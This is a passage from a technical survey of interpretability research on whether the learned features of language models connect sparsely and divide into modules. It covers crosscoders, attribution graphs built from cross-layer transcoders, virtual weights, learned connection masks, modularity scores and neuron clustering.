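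In the middle layer, crosscoders trained with a moderate penalty kept 63 per cent of their performance from before the deletion, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary crosscoders. Performance here means the share of the loss caused by switching off the MLP layer that the reconstruction recovers. A stronger penalty concentrated the input further but halved the crosscoder's performance before any deletion. Automatic interpretability scores hardly changed.

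The effect is clearer than the one SCALAR found for JSAEs, but the penalty directly trains the crosscoder to pass the test. It also measures sparsity on one token at a time, so a graph pooled over all the text might still be dense. The experiment covers connections from latents to neurons in MLP layers; attention and normalisation remain for later work.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead trains each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. It estimates how strongly the latents connect by multiplying one layer's decoder vectors by the next layer's encoder vectors. In GPT-2 small, the five strongest connections from each latent made up 49.5 per cent of the total, compared with 24.5 per cent for TopK SAEs. The results were similar in seven other models. A version in which all layers shared one encoder did worse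 than ordinary SAEs. This suggests that sharing latents doesn't guarantee sparse connections, although staircase SAEs differ from that version because they also share decoders and add new latents in each layer.

These percentages are surprisingly high. Kaneko and colleagues also calculate the effective number of later latents that each latent connects to, and get about 16 for their method and 39 for TopK SAEs. If the 12,288 latents in each layer had vectors of equal length pointing in random directions, the number would be about 9,000. Trained latents don't point in random directions, but fitting so many into 768 dimensions should still produce a lot of weak overlap. It isn't clear why even the ordinary SAEs show so little.

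Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective partly determines these measures, so they also delete latents. Removing between one and eight of the most active latents in a layer raised the KL divergence by an average of 0.216, compared with 0.185 for the strongest alternative. This shows that the most active latents matter more to the model's output. But deleting a latent removes all its effects at once, so the test can't show whether those effects ran through a few connections or many.

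## Feature graphs of whole models

Most of the tests so far measure connections across one layer or between two neighboring ones. A model's answer to a prompt usually depends on chains of features that run through many layers, so researchers also draw graphs that span the whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduces one way to do this, which produces a separate "attribution graph" for each prompt.

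### Building an attribution graph

The method begins by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a CLT has latents at every layer, and each latent reads the residual stream at its own layer but helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and of all later ones. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents and the predicted MLP output are

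$$\mathbf{z}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{z}^{\ell'}$$

The loss rewards accurate predictions and penalizes active latents. It has no term for connections between latents, so it doesn't directly train the graph to be sparse. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much bigger model, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

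A model that runs on the CLT alone is only a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The original had predicted the next token correctly on all of these test prompts, with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy by adding an error term at each layer and token, equal to the part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to predict. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original.

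Freezing leaves only one kind of nonlinearity, the JumpReLU in each latent. The effect of a source latent $s$ on the input to a later latent $t$ is therefore linear, and the edge between them has strength

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. All the edges into a latent add up exactly to its input.

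Suppressing latents in the real model provides only limited evidence for these edges. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the intervention use the same vectors. Tests of longer chains are more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. When the group disturbed the frozen copy and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the similarity fell over further layers.

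### What remains after pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning the graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then, among those nodes, the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, but that is still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

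Most of that reduction comes from removing nodes. Keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves a hundredth of the possible pairs, so the graph would have 100 times fewer edges even if it stayed just as dense. Removing edges between the surviving nodes accounts for the remaining factor of five. By this rough calculation, each surviving node keeps about a fifth of its possible connections. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, for instance, would have about 67 edges per node. The graph is small because few latents matter much to the output, but those latents still interact fairly densely.

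Edge strengths are certainly uneven. The strongest fifth of the edges carries 98 per cent of the total, compared with about 44 per cent if the strengths followed a normal distribution. However, the pruning scores each edge partly by the importance of the node it leads to, so some of the unevenness comes from differences between nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare their graphs with graphs of individual neurons and of ordinary transcoders, but not with graphs of an untrained model, so we don't know how uneven the strengths would be without training.

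The amount of computation left in the graph depends on how hard one prunes. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Share of influence kept when removing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens in the graph, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The rest comes from error terms, which here include the pruned nodes.

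Error terms are substantial even before pruning. In an example graph that the group presents as representative, completeness was 0.80, so a fifth of the weighted input came from errors. A stricter measure, the replacement score, follows whole paths from the output back to the prompt's tokens. It was 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence on the output started in an error term. With ordinary transcoders at each layer, completeness was 0.78 and the replacement score was 0.37.

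The gap between the two kinds of transcoder on the stricter score may come mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If each step with the CLT loses 20% of the influence to errors, $0.8^{2.3}$, or 0.60, remains at the output. A similar loss of 22% per step with ordinary transcoders leaves $0.78^{3.7}$, or 0.40. Both results are close to the reported scores.

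Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so a reader can't tell which features the term depends on. If the CLT captures the simple parts of a computation and misses the complicated ones, the graph will look sparser than the model is. In one extreme case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the group couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

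Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits the connections that determine where the model attends. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and the word "Aunt" appears again later. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. To show this, the graph would need edges from pairs of features, one at the second "Aunt" and one at the earlier "Sally", and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made the graph essentially useless.

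### Short paths that the model may not take

A CLT can also simplify a graph by merging steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven latents, all for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read and is reasonable if the later layers only amplify the same information. But some of the Copenhagen latents also activated a latent for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange, though it may be part of how the model works.

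The penalty on active latents encourages such merging. For a latent with activation $z$ whose concatenated decoder vectors have length $r$, the penalty is proportional to $\tanh(c\,r\,z)$, where $c$ is a constant. If $c = 1$ and a computation has three steps in three layers, three latents with activation 1 and decoder length 1 have a total penalty of $3\tanh(1)$, or 2.28. A single latent with activation 1 that writes the same three outputs has decoder length $\sqrt{3}$ and a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt{3})$, or 0.94. Whenever the first step is enough to predict the other two, training favors the single latent, even if the model actually takes three steps.

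*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes known logical functions. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) matched the model's behavior but represented multi-step circuits as sums of single-step ones. A graph's simplicity can therefore come from the CLT rather than the model, even though the CLT's loss has no term for connections.

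### From one prompt to all prompts

Like a measure on one token at a time, a graph for one prompt can leave out most of a latent's inputs. In the group's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a latent for sums that end in 5 gets input on the prompt "36+59=" from a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. On other prompts, the input comes from a latent for adding numbers that end in 7 and 8. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to a number that ends in 5, so if each pair has its own latent, the graph for one prompt shows one connection out of ten.

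Ten inputs are still few, and one simple rule describes them all. Most latents have no such rule, so counting all their inputs requires a description of the connections that doesn't depend on the prompt.

The weights of the CLT offer one. The virtual weight from latent $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to latent $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is the direct effect of the first on the second through the residual stream:

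$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The formula adds up everything $s$ writes before layer $\ell_t$ and measures how much of it lies along the direction that $t$ reads. The resulting weight is the same on every input. An edge in an attribution graph is this weight times the activation of $s$, plus contributions through attention, which vary with the prompt. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses CLT weights to read circuits in vision transformers, because this gives a global view without attributing over a large dataset for every pair of features.

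### Large weights that are never used

Millions of latents share one residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Many of these weights are interference, as the theory of superposition predicts. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a latent that makes the model name a game, and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games.

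They then took 1,000 latents from their addition graphs and checked which pairs were ever active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Pairs with small weights were often never active together. More surprisingly, the same was true of a significant proportion of pairs with the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile. If two latents are never active together, the first probably never affects the second, however large the weight between them. The group treats this as suggestive, because a larger sample might include tokens on which these pairs are active together. Two latents may also never be active together because a strong negative weight lets one suppress the other, in which case the weight matters a great deal.

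One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two latents occur together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the average activation of $s$, with more weight on tokens where $t$ is strongly active. A weight of 0.5 between latents that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1 if $s$ has the value 10 whenever $t$ is active. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the game latent this way, many more of them made sense.

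This correction also makes it harder to tell whether the model is sparse. Latents for Chinese text and latents for Python code rarely occur together, so the corrected weights between them would be close to zero even if the virtual weights were random. A sparse graph of corrected weights may therefore reflect which topics occur together in the text. Ameisen and colleagues found that the statistics changed the ranking a lot and raised some extremely small virtual weights to the top. The correction also misses suppression, because a latent that always switches another off never occurs with it.

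The group got better results by keeping only latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems with numbers below 100. Most edges among these latents were interpretable, and they formed a general version of the circuit for "36+59=". This is good evidence of structure on a narrow task, but it doesn't show that the same latents have few connections on other text.

### Counting the useful connections

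Interference is easier to measure in a small model. A 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread study expands the 2.9 million parameters of a one-layer language model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. The researchers score each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much the predictions would change without it. For a sample of weights, they also measure helpfulness, which is how much the loss would rise without the weight.

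The clearest example of interference involves the token "IN". Its largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output makes "utions" more likely as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. This path involves no transcoder, so badly chosen latents can't be causing the interference.

Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by 0.01, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 per cent is about 50 million weights. If they were spread evenly, each latent would directly affect about 600 of the 4,096 possible next tokens. The predictions were much worse when the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the weights, which is close to the number of parameters in the original model.

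A better way of choosing weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, though many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that 2.43 per cent of all weights provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. They added up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, and deleting many together could do more or less damage than that sum. Even 2.43 per cent is about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model.

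The researchers conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, and suspect that a better basis would help more than a better filter. Their model is tiny and some of its latents respond to several unrelated things, so the result may not carry over to larger models or better dictionaries. It does show that establishing global sparsity requires a fixed set of connections, small enough to study, that preserves the model's predictions across all its text. A collection of sparse attribution graphs isn't sufficient evidence, because each graph may use different connections. Olah and colleagues explain that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

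### Learning which connections to keep

In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), a LessWrong post about early-stage work, Jacob Drori tried to learn such a fixed set directly by training dictionaries and a mask on their virtual weights at the same time. Each entry of the mask is 0 or 1 and stays the same on every input, so two latents are either always or never connected.

Each layer has a CLT for its MLP and an SAE for its attention output. These dictionaries can run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, each dictionary reads the original model's activations. In the sparsely connected mode, it reads only from earlier latents, through the virtual weights that the mask lets through:

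$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u}\big(M_{ud}\odot V_{ud}\big)\,\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_u\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the later dictionary, $u$ runs over the earlier ones, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask $M_{ud}$ and the virtual weights $V_{ud}$ entry by entry. The formula omits the constant offsets. For connections into attention latents, the full version also multiplies by attention probabilities. The method takes these probabilities and the normalization factors from the original model. Drori applies the formula layer by layer, so the latents computed in one layer become the inputs to the next.

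The exception to this sparsity is that every latent also receives the original token embedding directly, through a dense connection that the mask doesn't cover. A latent with 100 counted connections can therefore also use any information in the current token's embedding.

Gradient descent can't train a 0-or-1 mask in the usual way, because a small change to a parameter almost never flips an entry, so the gradient is zero. Drori gives each entry a trainable number $L$ and computes a soft value $M_{\text{soft}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(L)$ between 0 and 1. The mask entry $M$ is 1 if the soft value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Training then uses

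$$(M - M_{\text{soft}})_{\text{no gradient}} + M_{\text{soft}}$$

If $L = 0.2$, the soft value is 0.55 and the mask entry is 1. The expression gives 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, so the model runs with the connection fully on. The gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant, so only the soft value can change. This method, called a straight-through estimator, lets training lower $L$ gradually until the soft value drops below 0.5 and the connection turns off.

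The total loss has four parts:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{recons}} + \alpha_2 \tilde{L}_{\text{recons}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_4 L_{\text{mask}}$$

- $L_{\text{recons}}$ is the reconstruction error in the ordinary mode. It gives the dictionaries a stable training signal, because in the sparse mode early mistakes corrupt the inputs to every later layer.
- $\tilde{L}_{\text{recons}}$ is the reconstruction error in the sparse mode.
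- $L_{\text{faithful}}$ is meant to keep the sparse connections a faithful approximation of the original model's circuits. Without it, the sparse mode might reach the right activations by a different computation.
- $L_{\text{mask}}$ penalizes connections, and raising its weight leaves fewer of them.

Drori's mask produces a stricter kind of sparsity than a JSAE. It removes connections completely and for all text, whereas a JSAE's Jacobian penalty makes most connections weak on each token, so an analyst still has to choose a threshold. The mask can also keep negative weights, which lets it represent suppression. Like the Jacobian penalty, the crosscoder penalty in *Interactions between crosscoder features* doesn't produce a fixed graph.

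Kaneko and colleagues also train dictionaries for a whole model, but without a mask. They first train each layer's transcoder to predict the next layer's activations, with many latents active. Then they work backwards from the output, using fewer active latents and training each transcoder to predict the next layer's latents, while the layers already finished stay frozen. This encourages latents in neighboring layers to match, but it doesn't remove any virtual weights.

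### Results on Pythia-70M

Drori tested the method on the six-layer Pythia-70M. The main result is a curve of reconstruction error against the median number of connections per latent, counting only latents that were active at least once in about a million tokens. The error fell as the number of connections rose, but leveled off well above that of ordinary dictionaries, because mistakes build up from layer to layer even when the mask keeps every connection.

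Many latents also died, meaning they never became active. The problem was about as bad in standard dictionaries trained for comparison, so the mask is probably not the main cause. Even more latents were dead in the sparse mode. Drori notes that if fewer than 12.5 per cent of a dictionary's latents are alive, it has fewer working latents than the layer has dimensions. For a layer with 512 dimensions, that threshold implies 4,096 latents per dictionary.

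Dead latents make the connection counts harder to judge. A latent in the fourth layer's attention dictionary can take input from 24,576 latents across six earlier dictionaries. 100 connections would be 0.4 per cent of these if all were alive, but about 4 per cent of the live ones if only a tenth were.

To see whether the connections made sense, Drori inspected a run with about 100 connections per latent. He looked at the first three living latents in each of four dictionaries rather than selecting good examples. One latent responded to capitalized words after "of" and had 169 inputs. Others responded to biographies, to function definitions in code, or to countries and companies in the news. One had no discernible pattern. Many of the strongest connections seemed reasonable.

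Drori describes the latents and connections as fairly interpretable, but doubts that they offer much more insight than ordinary dictionaries with their largest virtual weights, and says the work should have included this comparison. Drori expects an obvious benefit only below about 20 connections per latent. The experiment shows that one can train a fixed sparse graph of a small model, but it does not show that such a graph can be both accurate and simple enough to read.

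It is also unclear how the method would scale. A mask needs an entry for every pair of latents in different layers, and a CLT with 10 million latents has roughly 50 trillion such pairs. Olah and colleagues worry that large models may need billions of latents. Drori suggests training without a mask at first, then using co-occurrence to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate inputs for each latent, but this would bring back the problem with suppression.

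### When the dictionary makes the graph dense

Drori also found cases in which the dictionaries missed the direction that later latents used. The cause was feature splitting, in which a general feature is divided into narrow latents, as with the plural nouns earlier. Suppose five later latents each respond to any animal. If the dictionary has a single "animal" latent, the graph needs five connections. If the dictionary instead has 200 latents for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, the graph needs 1,000.

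A measure computed one token at a time may not detect the difference. In a sentence about an elephant, only the elephant latent is active, so each later latent receives input from just one animal latent. A fixed mask, however, has to keep all 1,000 connections to cover every animal. The density that Drori's method finds may therefore come partly from the dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues also found splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew. In the acronym example, three latents responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. The group combines such latents by hand into "supernodes", which makes the graph easier to read but takes a lot of work. The simplest published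 diagrams are therefore sparse partly because of this manual grouping.

One could test how much of the density comes from splitting by comparing the virtual weights of the narrow latents. If the 200 animal latents affect the five later latents in the same proportions, differing only in overall strength, one "animal" variable could replace them all. Some of the density is in the network itself if, for example, the elephant and lizard latents affect the later latents in different proportions.

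Drori suggests Matryoshka SAEs as one remedy. These train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that general latents survive alongside specific ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another, which represents the computation as a sparse mixture of linear transforms because individual transcoder latents can divide it too finely.

Changing the SAE may not solve the problem. Drori cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that a network may use both the general direction and the specific ones, in different contexts. Suppose the activation for an elephant is $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is common to all animals and $\mathbf{e}$ is particular to elephants. A dictionary with one latent for $\mathbf{a}$ and another for $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{e}$ has a latent for each direction the network uses. But if both are active, they reconstruct $2\mathbf{a}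 + \mathbf{e}$, which counts $\mathbf{a}$ twice. Reducing the elephant latent to $\mathbf{e}$ fixes the reconstruction, but then a later feature that reads the whole elephant direction needs two inputs instead of one. So if a dictionary's latents have to add up to the activations, some later features may need more than one input, even if the network's computation is sparse.

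## Measuring whether the graph divides into modules

Even a sparse graph of a whole model may be too large to read at once. An analyst could study it one part at a time if it divided into modules, which are groups of features with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

A sparse graph doesn't necessarily divide into modules. Suppose each of 1,000 features connects at random to 20 others. Only 2 per cent of the possible connections exist, but even the best division into two equal halves will typically cut more than a quarter of them. A dense graph, meanwhile, can divide cleanly. If two groups of 50 features are each fully connected internally, with a single connection between the groups, about half of all possible connections exist, but separating the groups cuts only one.

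### The modularity score

The usual measure of how well a graph divides is the modularity score, $Q$. Let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the connection between features $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ the total strength of all the connections at feature $i$, and $m$ the total strength in the graph. For a given division into groups,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

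where $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two features are in the same group and 0 if they aren't. The term $k_ik_j/2m$ is the strength one would expect between $i$ and $j$ if the connections were rewired at random while each feature kept its total. So $Q$ is the share of the graph's strength that lies inside groups, minus the share expected by chance.

For example, two chains of three features, $a_1$–$a_2$–$a_3$ and $b_1$–$b_2$–$b_3$, might be joined by a connection between $a_1$ and $b_2$, with all five connections having strength 1. If each chain is a group, four of the five connections lie inside groups. Each group has half of the connection ends, so the share expected by chance is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and $Q$ is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. If $a_3$ and $b_3$ swap groups, only two connections lie inside groups. The chance share is still 0.5, so $Q$ falls to −0.1. If all six features are in one group,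 $Q$ is 0.

A large graph has too many possible divisions to try them all, so the Leiden algorithm (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2019) searches for a good one. It starts with each feature in its own group and moves features between groups whenever this raises the score. It then splits groups whose parts are poorly connected, treats each resulting group as a single node, and repeats the process. The algorithm is fast, but it doesn't always find the best division.

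Modularity also has a resolution parameter $\gamma$, normally 1, that multiplies the chance term. Lower values lead to fewer, larger groups. In the six-feature graph, the two chains score $0.8 - 0.5\gamma$ and the single group scores $1 - \gamma$, so the single group scores highest when $\gamma$ is below 0.4. The number of modules therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of $\gamma$.

### Why degeneracy might favor modules

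Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect modules in trained networks, extending their argument that learning favors degenerate networks, whose parameters can change in many directions without affecting the output. They call these free directions, and argue that changing parameters along a free direction in one module can't interfere with the free directions in another.

Within a module, moving along one free direction can stop another from being free. Suppose an input $x$ passes through two weights in a row, both zero, so that the output $w_1w_2x$ is zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so each is a free direction. But changing both makes the output nonzero, with an error proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$. The settings with no error form a cross in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the effective parameter count is 1. If both weights could change together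 without causing an error, the count would be 0.

When two modules share no variables and have separate outputs, the error is a sum of one term per module, with no product like $w_1^2w_2^2$ linking them. The total number of free directions is then the sum of the numbers in each module. For a given set of free directions, this arrangement has the lowest effective parameter count.

Now suppose a few variables in the first module feed into the second. A change to the first module that alters one of these variables also alters the second module's input, so the change may stop being free when the second module's parameters change. Only changes that leave all the linking variables unchanged are sure to remain free, so each linking variable reduces the network's freedom.

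### Adding connections by their logarithms

The cost should depend on the strength of the link. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate this cost using the finite error cutoff $\epsilon$ from their effective parameter count, below which two networks count as the same.

If a linking variable shifts by $\Delta$ and reaches the second module through a weight $w$, the squared error is roughly $w^2\Delta^2$. This is below $\epsilon$ when $\Delta^2$ is below $\epsilon/w^2$, so weakening the link has the same effect as raising the cutoff $\epsilon$.

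Each lost free direction multiplies the volume of acceptable parameter settings by about $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If a link of strength 1 costs $c$ free directions, it multiplies the volume by $\epsilon^{c/2}$, and a link of strength $w$ multiplies it by $(\epsilon/w^2)^{c/2}$. Comparing the logarithms of the two gives the cost of the weaker link:

$$c\,\frac{\log(\epsilon/w^2)}{\log \epsilon} \;=\; c\,\frac{\log\big(w/\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)}{\log\big(1/\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)}$$

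The penalty is $c$ for a link of strength 1 and falls to zero as the strength drops to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Links weaker than this cutoff count as absent. The penalties for links through different variables add up, so the total depends on the sum of the logarithms of the ratio of strength to cutoff.

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the strength cutoff is 0.01. A link of strength 1 is 100 times the cutoff, so it counts as 2, the base-10 logarithm of 100. A link of strength 0.1 is 10 times the cutoff, so it counts as 1. Two links of strength 0.1 therefore count as much as one link of strength 1, although their combined strength is only a fifth as great.

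Weak links count heavily under this rule. A hundred links of strength 0.02 count about as much as 15 links of strength 1. If a network computes in superposition, whether its graph seems to have modules could depend on whether its many weak links fall just above or just below the cutoff.

Bushnaq and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic that holds only if all else is equal. It keeps the parameters that link the modules fixed, so it doesn't cover free directions that involve changing them. Most good solutions might not be modular, and the most degenerate ones might not be either, though they know of no compelling reason to expect this. They offer the logarithmic rule as a rough starting point. It assumes that the linking variables limit the network independently, which they consider unlikely in practice.

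They propose to look for circuits by dividing the graph into modules so as to minimize the sum of these logarithms between modules. Taken literally, this criterion favors putting everything in one module, because nothing then lies between modules. The search needs some reward for dividing the graph, which the chance term in $Q$ provides.

### Modules in the LIB graphs

In their experiments with the local interaction basis, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each edge's strength with its logarithm over a cutoff, then ran the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph. They used edge ablation to set the cutoff at the strength of the weakest edge that the network needed to keep its accuracy.

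Modular addition is a good test because the network handles several frequencies that should be mostly independent of one another. Ideally, each module would contain the features for one frequency. In one of the five networks, the modules mostly separated the three main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the group had picked this network because it gave the simplest graph, and had lowered the resolution parameter from 1 to 0.5 to get this division. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the group concludes that the algorithm doesn't reliably find the right modules.

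Tuning the resolution is reasonable when the right division is known, because it shows that some setting can recover it. In a language model, nobody knows what that division is. The researchers found no evidence of modules in their graphs of language models, which were also fairly dense. They judged the modules by the features inside them, and did not delete whole modules or compare the modules' scores with those of random graphs.

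The score also differs from what the group wanted to measure, the smallest number of features one would have to remove to disconnect two modules. That number matches the theory, in which the cost depends on the number of linking variables, but finding it takes too much computation. They therefore used $Q$, which counts edges, as an approximation.

The two measures can rank graphs in opposite orders. Suppose two groups each have 20 internal connections. In one graph, a single feature in the first group connects to ten features in the second. In another, three features in the first group each connect to a different feature in the second. Separating the groups requires removing one feature in the first graph and three in the second. Yet $Q$ is 0.30 for the first graph and 0.43 for the second, because the first has more connections between the groups.

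Taking logarithms of the edges doesn't solve this problem. If the ten connections from the single feature each have a strength of 0.1, one can treat them as one link with a total strength of 1, which counts as 2 in the units of the earlier example. But the Leiden algorithm's input graph has ten separate edges that each count as 1, for a total of 10.

This matters in transformers because the variance feature that the group added to handle layer normalization connects to every other feature. Removing it takes out only one feature, but also hundreds of edges that can cross between modules.

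### Two faults of the score

Random graphs can also have a high $Q$, so a high $Q$ alone isn't evidence of modules. If each of 1,000 features connects at random to two others, the graph consists of closed loops, usually a few long ones. Cutting the loops into stretches of about 32 features gives a $Q$ of around 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. These stretches aren't real groups, since the cuts could go anywhere.

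The chance term doesn't prevent this because it gives the expected result for a division chosen in advance. The Leiden algorithm searches through many divisions and keeps the best, so accidental clumps can raise its score. Random graphs with more connections score lower, but still above zero. The fair comparison is with the best score the same search finds on random graphs of similar density.

The second fault is that $Q$ can miss small modules in a large graph. For example, a graph might have 30 groups of five features arranged in a ring, with all the features in a group connected to one another and a single connection joining each group to the next. The natural division into 30 groups has a $Q$ of 0.876, but merging neighboring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. This happens because the number of connections expected by chance between two small groups shrinks as the graph grows. Once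 that number falls below one, even a single connection is more than expected, so merging the two groups raises $Q$.

If all connections have the same strength, two groups joined by one connection merge whenever each has fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ connection ends. In a graph with 50 million connections, like the pruned graph of the one-layer language model, $\sqrt{2m}$ is 10,000. A group could have almost 5,000 internal connections and still merge with its neighbor. Many circuits that researchers hope to find are much smaller. A higher resolution parameter would separate them, but it could also break up larger modules.

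### Clusters of neurons

The older approach treats neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights between them as edge weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classifiers and included the comparison with random graphs needed for a modularity score.

They used a different score, the normalized cut or n-cut. For each cluster, it takes the share of connection strength that leads out of the cluster, then adds up these shares:

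$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength between cluster $X_i$ and the rest of the network, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength at each neuron in the cluster, summed over those neurons. Lower scores are better. Finding the best division is computationally intractable for large networks, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also notes. Both papers therefore use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem.

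Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer, clustering them all in the same way. A trained network counts as relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies. This was usually true of simple networks trained to recognise digits or clothing, especially those trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. It was also true of six large networks for classifying photographs. Small convolutional networks gave mixed results.

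The differences are statistically clear but small. In one test, the group trained simple networks on handwritten digits, pruned 90 per cent of the weights, and divided each network into ten clusters. Each trained network was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Dividing the n-cut by ten gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it:

| Network and division | Share leading outside |
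|---|---|
| Ten equal clusters chosen without looking at the weights | 90% |
| Shuffled weights | 74% |
| Trained weights | 71% |
| Trained weights, with dropout | 67% |

The first row is the value expected by chance, and the other rows are group averages. Most of the improvement over arbitrary clusters also appears in the shuffled networks, where it can only come from the search for clusters. Even with dropout, two-thirds of a typical cluster's connection strength leads outside it, so an analyst could hardly study the cluster on its own. When the networks were divided into only two clusters, none of the pruned ones was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

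The n-cut can also be low because a few small groups of neurons are almost disconnected from the rest. This happened in some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, which had an n-cut near zero. Filan and colleagues felt that this near-zero score didn't describe the bulk of the network, so they retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

One experiment used a task meant to encourage modules. Each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum, so it could process each half separately before combining the results. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw two images of the same digit and only had to identify it. This is consistent with separate tasks producing separate clusters, but the experiment compared only clusterability scores. A more direct test would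 switch off one cluster and check whether the network could still recognize the digit in the other half of the image.

Graphs of neuron weights have the same problem as virtual weights, in that a large weight counts as a strong connection even if the network almost never uses it. The LIB graphs avoid this by measuring the effects that occur when the network runs on actual inputs.

### Features that are active together

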